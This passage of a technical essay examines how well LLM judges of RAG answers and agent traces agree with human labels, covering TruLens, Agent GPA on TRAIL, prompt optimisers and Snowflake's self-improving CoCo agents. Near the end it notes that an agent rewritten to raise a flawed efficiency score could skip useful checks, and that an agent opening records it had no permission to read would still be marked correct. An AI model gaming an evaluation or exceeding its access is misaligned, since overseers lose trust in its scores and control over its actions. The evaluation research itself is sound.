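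A developer can also correct a judge without changing its prompt, by changing the score a claim needs to pass. *Verify with Caution* tested this with MiniCheck on RAGTruth. It chose the cut-off that best reproduced the human-labelled share of unsupported claims in one system's output, then applied that cut-off to the other five systems. On answers to search questions, this reduced the average error in MiniCheck's estimates of that share from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. MiniCheck had flagged too many claims there, so the correction made it more lenient. A judge that passes too many claims would need a higher cut-off. The TruLens judge allows fewer such adjustments because it gives only four scores. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* also notes that the strongest language models gain little from tuning the cut-off.

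### The other judges and the optimisers that failed

The method helped the other two judges less. For context relevance, precision rose from 0.472 to 0.513, recall fell from 0.903 to 0.866, and F1 rose from 0.620 to 0.644. The corrected judge was still lenient. Snowflake suggested bringing the prompt's criteria closer to the human assessors' criteria, which would address the mismatch between the two scales directly.

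For answer relevance, the team instead tried to raise recall. Recall rose from 0.605 to 0.655, while precision fell from 1.000 to 0.992. These figures fit a sample of 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant answers, or a multiple of that. In a sample of that size, the judge would have accepted ten more relevant answers and one irrelevant one with the new prompt.

The optimiser had added a warning to "Be cautious of false negatives, as they are heavily penalized". Nobody penalises the judge when it scores an answer, so the warning seems to come from the optimiser's loss function. The answer relevance prompt that Snowflake printed in January does not include it. This omission and the outdated kappa in the same post suggest that the post mixed two versions of the judge.

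Datta and colleagues had first tried the optimisers without this guidance, and none of them improved the judges. The optimisers in DSPy, a library for building and tuning language-model programs, added worked examples to the prompt, but the examples didn't seem to help with new inputs. TextGrad failed when the team ran it on the whole benchmark or a random sample. They hypothesised that a mixed set produces conflicting criticism, because fixing some mistakes requires a stricter judge and fixing others a more lenient one. A slice where most mistakes are of one kind would give more consistent advice. This is plausible, but Snowflake published no scores for the failed runs.

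The failure also doesn't rule out DSPy for this purpose. *Align judges with humans*, from Snowflake's competitor Databricks, describes correcting judges with SIMBA, a DSPy optimiser that learns from experts' feedback. Databricks reports that this improved agreement with people by 30 to 50%, though it too sells evaluation tools. TruLens has since added a different optimiser, GEPA, in *TruLens 2.8.1* (Reini, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2026).

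### How well the team separated tuning from testing

A prompt can look better than it is if people test it on the same examples they used to choose it. Datta and colleagues divided their data into training, validation and test splits, but they accepted a new prompt only if it improved results on the test split. They therefore needed further examples for an independent test.

For groundedness, they tuned on samples from LLM-AggreFact's original test set of 29,000 examples and kept its development set as the holdout. The separation wasn't complete, because the scores that led them to target precision are identical to the earlier prompt's scores on the holdout. But knowing that a judge is too lenient is very different from fitting a prompt to particular claims, and it could hardly account for 1,416 fewer false passes. A more important limit is that the holdout comes from the same 11 data sets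 as the tuning samples, including RAGTruth, so it shows only that the prompt works on new claims from those sources.

The other two judges apparently had no such holdout, so their scores may be inflated, though only slightly, since a few added sentences can't contain hundreds of answers. Even slight inflation could account for the corrected context relevance judge's lead over MLflow's, which is less than 0.005 in F1.

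The error counts also suggest that the team averaged the groundedness scores over the 11 data sets. If the counts cover all 11,000 examples, the corrected judge agreed with the human labels 84% of the time, and its kappa would be about 0.68 instead of the published 0.536. Averaging over data sets could produce the lower figure, because a small, difficult set gets as much weight as a large one. The benchmark's own leaderboard averages this way, but Snowflake does not say whether it did the same. If it did, the lower kappa is the better guide for a developer with a new kind of document, because it gives less weight to the sources that supplied the most claims.

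An experiment in TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) separated the stages more strictly. It split 72 news summaries from SummEval into three groups of 24, with no article in more than one group. The first group was for finding the judge's mistakes, the second for choosing between new prompts and the third for a single final test. The original judge, running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was again too lenient. It gave 13 of the first 24 summaries at least 0.8, while experts had rated only seven that high. The new prompt had the judge award separate points for the main event, the supporting context and the focus of the summary.

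In the final test, the average error fell from 0.127 to 0.103. Both versions accepted all 13 good summaries, but the new one accepted four of the 11 poor ones, while the old one accepted two, and kappa dropped from 0.830 to 0.655. A difference of two summaries is too small to show that the prompt made the judge more lenient, but the results show that a prompt can bring scores closer to human ratings on average and still let more bad answers through at a particular cut-off.

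### Choosing a judge with one's own examples

TruLens' *Choosing an OpenAI Judge Model for Your RAG Evals*, a 2026 guide, holds that the right model depends on a developer's data, not on a leaderboard. It provides 84 labelled examples, four for each judge in each of seven fields (finance, healthcare, law, customer support, insurance, education and technology). Three small models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano) score every example three times, and the developer compares their average error, speed and cost. The guide publishes no scores and recommends no model. It advises developers to replace its examples with labelled examples from their own application.

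TruLens left out GPT-5 models because a bug sometimes made its code extract the score from the wrong part of the reply. A judge can therefore be unreliable even when its model gives a sensible score.

The guide treats models as tied if their errors differ by no more than the best model's variation between trials, and it breaks ties by speed and cost. But repeating the same examples measures only the judge's randomness. With 12 examples per field, a completely wrong score on one example adds 0.083 to a model's average error, and a consistent model will repeat that mistake in all three trials. One example could therefore be enough to produce a clear winner under this rule. A developer worried about false passes also has to count them separately.

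The human labels also need to match the judge's instructions. Five of the 28 answer relevance examples are polite refusals, such as declining to say whether to buy a stock, and their labels are 0.9 or 1. The January 2025 prompt requires a 0 for refusals, so a judge that followed it perfectly would have an average error of at least 0.16 across the 28 examples because of those five. Either way of scoring refusals could suit a particular application, but a developer has to choose one before comparing models.

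A judge's benchmark score may not hold for a different model, even when the prompt stays the same. The TruLens home page still cites the 0.81 groundedness F1 as evidence that its judges are best in class "out of the box". That score came from GPT-4o, but the guide lists GPT-4o mini as the default, so a developer who kept the default was not using the judge that Datta and colleagues had tested.

Changing the documents can affect a judge's leniency as much as changing the model. In *Verify with Caution*, GPT-4 Turbo passed 30% of the ungrounded claims in summaries of meetings and 59% in summaries of media interviews. Its false-pass rate ranged from 14.5% to 71.2% across all the data sets, so the average of 34.1% would have been a poor estimate for many of them.

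TruLens' *Golden Set Generation* describes a tool that helps developers build their own test sets by sampling real answers for people to label. One option selects the answers whose scores are closest to the cut-off. That would miss many of a lenient judge's worst mistakes, which are unsupported answers with high scores, so a developer looking for false passes should also sample from the answers the judge accepted. The exported file includes the judge's score for each answer as context for the person labelling it. Hiding that column would be safer, because the NIST judges agreed with GPT-4o much more often when they saw its label first.

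## Judging AI agents: agreement with humans and repeatability

The RAG triad scores one answer and the passages retrieved for it, but an AI agent also writes a plan, calls tools such as a web search or a payments system, reads the results and often changes the plan before it answers. A judge that reads only the final answer misses these steps, which are recorded in a trace.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) used a simulated customer-support desk to measure what a judge misses when it sees only the request and the reply. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 copies with one planted fault each. Some faults left the reply unchanged, such as when the agent refunded the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible. In four categories of faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge with 14 billion parameters flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged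 the matching correct runs equally often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 invented promises in replies to customers. A judge that sees the whole trace can still miss faults that its instructions don't emphasise.

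### Six judges for one trace

Datta and colleagues give each judge one narrow task, a method they call Agent GPA (Goal-Plan-Action). *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), on which Datta is corresponding author, described a first version with five metrics. The team has since revised the paper, and its main test now covers six judges.

| Judge | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Plan quality | Whether the plan was sound, given the tools and information available when the agent wrote it |
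| Plan adherence | Whether the agent carried out its plan and explained any departures |
| Tool selection | Whether the agent chose the most suitable tool for each subtask |
| Tool calling | Whether the agent gave tools valid inputs and read their outputs correctly |
| Logical consistency | Whether each step follows from earlier information and instructions |
| Execution efficiency | Whether the agent avoided repeated or wasted steps |

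Each judge gives a score from 0 to 3 and cites the steps where it found a problem. The prompts also keep the judges from assessing the same things. The plan quality judge must ignore everything that happened after the agent wrote the plan, so a good plan doesn't lose marks because a website was down. The tool selection judge must not penalise a badly formed query, because that error falls under tool calling. For the main test, the team added a description of the agent and examples of typical errors.

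### What the judges caught

TRAIL is a public collection of agent traces in which people have marked the errors. Datta and colleagues used the 117 traces from its GAIA part, which contain 570 marked errors. In these traces, a manager agent and a search agent research questions on the web. The team developed its prompts on 58 traces with 289 errors and kept 59 traces with 281 errors for the test. The judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Three people read the judges' output and decided for each error whether a judge had identified it and cited the right step.

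Together, the six judges caught 267 of the 281 errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). The general judge published with TRAIL, which looks for every kind of error in a single pass, caught 151 and located 87. With a description of the agent added to its prompt, it caught 154 and located 138. Based on the reported rates, the six judges missed 11 low-impact errors, three medium-impact ones and none of the 129 high-impact ones, such as invented data.

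The team attributes the gain to dividing the work, but a good part of it probably comes from tailoring the prompts. The team developed the narrow judges' prompts on half of the data set and did not do this for the general judge. In a later experiment, the narrow judges ran with only general criteria. The logical consistency judge caught 58% of the errors it was meant to find, and the plan quality judge caught 33%. Hand-written additions raised these rates to 84% and 52%.

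Snowflake's *What's Your Agent's GPA?* describes the 95% as "near-human-level performance". The test can't support that comparison, because the 95% is measured against human labels and no second person tried to find the same errors.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, argue that the results aren't directly comparable with others on TRAIL because the team tuned its prompts on part of the benchmark and left out some standard measures. They work for Deepchecks, a competing vendor, but their own results support dividing the evaluation into parts. When GPT-5.4 judged whole GAIA traces in one pass, people had marked an error in only 29% of the steps it flagged. The figure was 82% in a system that also assesses each step separately.

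### What the precision figures leave out

| Judge | Test errors in its remit | Recall | Precision | Same score as people (three-point scale) | Krippendorff's alpha across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 14 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 70% | 0.63 |
| Plan adherence | 65 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 86% | 0.83 |
| Tool selection | 104 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 87% | 0.91 |
| Tool calling | 128 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 73% | 0.88 |
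| Logical consistency | 140 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.73 |
| Execution efficiency | 119 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 36% | 0.93 |

The judges' precision ranges from 0.37 for plan quality to 0.88 for tool calling. Datta and colleagues argue that these figures understate the judges' precision because the human labels are incomplete. They found that the judges sometimes flagged real errors that TRAIL's annotators had missed, and these count as false alarms.

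The published numbers don't seem to include flags on steps with nothing wrong in them. The team also reports an accuracy for each of the six judges, and treating the 281 marked errors as the only cases reproduces all six figures. A "false positive" is then a real error that people had assigned to a different judge. The plan quality judge caught 10 of its own 14 errors and 17 that belonged to other judges, so its precision is 10/27, or 0.37. Precision in this sense measures only how well a judge keeps to its own type of error.

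A high false-positive rate can make a judge useless even if it has excellent recall. In Mohammadi's test, a model with 8 billion parameters caught 99% of the planted faults, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, measured false alarms directly for a different set of judges. Open-weight models flagged suspect steps by customer-service and coding agents, and three data scientists reviewed 1,131 of the flags. The reviewers rejected 25% outright. In another 26% the judge found the right step but explained the error badly, and in 49% both the step and the explanation were right. The best judge reached about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning.

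Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high cut the share of its flags that were mistaken from 41% to 16% (recalculated from the published counts). The reviewers looked only at flagged steps, so the study can't show how many errors the judges missed. The TRAIL test, by contrast, measures how many errors judges miss but not how many of their flags are mistaken.

### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

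To measure how much a judge's scores vary between runs, Datta and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same trace, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were unrelated to the traces. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Researchers normally use alpha to compare different raters, but Datta and colleagues treated five runs of one judge as five raters, so their alpha measures how consistently the judge rates the same trace.

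The execution efficiency judge has the highest alpha in the table, at 0.93, but by far the lowest agreement with people. To compare the judges' scores with human scores, the team merged the two middle grades, leaving a three-point scale. The execution efficiency judge matched the human score on 36% of the test traces, close to what guessing among three options would give.

Still, on the original four-point scale the judge came within one grade of the human score 95% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human ones. This pattern is consistent with a judge that ranks traces roughly as people do but scores them lower. Datta and colleagues suspect that it deducts points for errors that have little to do with efficiency. A developer could correct a steady bias by moving the cut-off, but would first have to find it by comparing the judge's scores with human ones, because rerunning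 the judge would only produce the same low scores.

The team also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between this judge and people. Ordinary kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so the team must have calculated this figure from different labels or given partial credit for near misses.

Across all six judges, agreement on the three-point scale averages 73%, or 81% without execution efficiency. The team also tested two of the judges on 17 traces from Snowflake Intelligence, the company's own data agent, and reported 82% agreement. The efficiency judge matched people on 15 of the 17, perhaps because its instructions for this test focused on whether the agent's database query did what the user wanted. With so few traces, a single one changes a judge's result by about six percentage points. Changing the model made a bigger difference, as the logical consistency judge matched people on 13 traces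 with Claude Sonnet 4 but on only five with GPT-4.1.

Alpha also depends on how different the traces are, much as kappa depends on the mix of claims. The efficiency judge's scores varied slightly less between runs on coding traces than on GAIA, yet its alpha on coding traces was only 0.62. If most traces deserve similar scores, even small variations between runs are large compared with the differences between traces.

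### Tuning the prompts automatically

Writing instructions by hand for every new agent is slow, so Datta and colleagues tried two prompt optimisers. GEPA uses a language model to analyse a prompt's failures and propose a better version, then keeps the versions that score well. Starting from the general criteria, it raised recall, the share of errors caught, on the GAIA test traces from 58% to 89% for logical consistency and from 33% to 76% for plan quality. On coding traces from TRAIL, recall for tool calling rose from 71% to 85%. Recall doesn't fall when a judge flags things that aren't errors.

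Another language model produced the figures by deciding whether a judge had caught each marked error. It was stricter than people: with identical prompts, it counted 78.6% of the errors in the tool calling judge's scope as caught, while people counted 96.9%. Datta and colleagues therefore compared the model's results only with one another. This was the right precaution, because the gap between the model and people is larger than the improvement in tool calling on the coding traces. The gap also leaves some doubt about the 95% in the main test, because either the model was too strict or the people were too generous.

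The second optimiser, OpenEvolve, had a different goal. It generates many variants of a prompt and builds on the best ones, and the team used it to make noisy judges more repeatable. It scored each variant on each trace by

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{1+\sigma} \times \text{penalty}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over five runs. The penalty factor is 1 if the variant's average score is within 0.2 of a reference score, and falls to 0.5 when the difference reaches 0.5. The team called the reference "ground truth", but it was the average score from ten runs of the original prompt.

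Suppose people would give a trace a score of 0.9 and the original judge averages 0.3. A variant that returns 0.3 every time gets the full fitness of 1, while one that returns the correct 0.9 every time gets 0.5. The optimiser would therefore keep the first variant, even though its score is consistently wrong.

OpenEvolve made the scores steadier, raising alpha from 0.63 to 0.81 for plan quality and from 0.54 to 0.74 for tool calling on the coding traces. The new plan quality rubric helps explain why. It attaches numbers to descriptions, such as 2.7 for a solid plan with one minor flaw, which makes it easier to give the same score twice. But checking whether such a plan deserves a 2.7 would require human scores. The tool calling gain may also be somewhat inflated, because the optimiser worked on 15 of the 31 traces used to measure it.

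### Matching the judge to the use

Datta and colleagues recommend high-recall judges where a person reviews every flag, and high-precision judges where the scores feed an automatic process, such as filtering data or rewarding a model during training. In their results on locating errors, for example, the plan adherence judge found 86% of the errors it was meant to catch, with a precision of 0.63. That suits debugging, because a developer can dismiss a bad flag. The tool calling judge found only 41% but had a precision of 0.88, so they recommend it for automatic use.

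The rule is sensible, but that 0.88 is weak support for applying it to the tool calling judge. The figure comes from the same set of marked errors, so it apparently doesn't count correct steps that the judge wrongly flagged, which are the mistakes that would discard good data. A developer would need to run the judge on many traces known to be correct. Even Mohammadi's judge, which raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs contained a fault, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

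### Using the scores to improve agents

Snowflake's newer tools use evaluation scores to rewrite agents, so a scoring error can introduce an error into the agent. In Snowflake's *Cortex Agent evaluations*, developers can choose metrics with or without an expected answer. Answer correctness compares the agent's answer with one the developer has prepared, while logical consistency relies on the judge's assessment of the trace.

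*Self-Improving Agents with CoCo*, a Snowflake guide by Reini and Botwick updated in September 2026, combines both kinds. CoCo, Snowflake's coding agent, collects past questions from an agent's logs and prepares verified answers. It then scores the agent, looks for patterns in the failures, rewrites the agent's instructions and scores the new version. One metric is execution efficiency. If the judge mistook a useful check for waste, rewriting the instructions to raise this score could lead the agent to skip the check. CoCo also scores the new version on the same questions that guided the rewriting, which can inflate the result.

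In *Best Practices for Evaluating Cortex Agents*, Reini, Botwick and Orimoloye advise developers to start improving an agent once the metrics are "well aligned with your human annotations". They also warn that scores from different versions of a judge aren't comparable. Only the oldest version runs on Claude Sonnet 4, the model Datta and colleagues used in their main test, so the published results on agreement with people don't cover the later versions.

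CoCoEvolve avoids this problem on tasks with known answers. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), with Datta as last author, describes using it to improve a data agent on DABStep, a set of 450 questions about payments. CoCo proposes each change after consulting the record of earlier attempts and testing its ideas on the live system. The benchmark then marks the agent's answers right or wrong. According to Snowflake's *CoCoEvolve* (2026), the program tracks results for each question, which exposes changes that fix one answer but break another.

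After tuning on 300 questions, the agent answered 92.8% of the 125 hard questions in the held-out set correctly, up from 8% for the stock agent. The agent scored 30.4% with GEPA and 78.4% with Meta-Harness, another optimiser. GEPA had changed only the agent's instructions, so the agent still calculated 26 fees one at a time and added them up itself, in one case getting 19.51 instead of 19.36. CoCoEvolve built a procedure that calculates the fees together in the database.

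The held-out result is much stronger evidence of improvement than a higher score from an LLM judge, because persuasive wording can't make a wrong answer such as 19.51 count as correct. But it covers only the answers. An agent that reached the right total after opening records it had no permission to read would still be marked correct, so a developer who cares about the steps still needs a way to check the trace.
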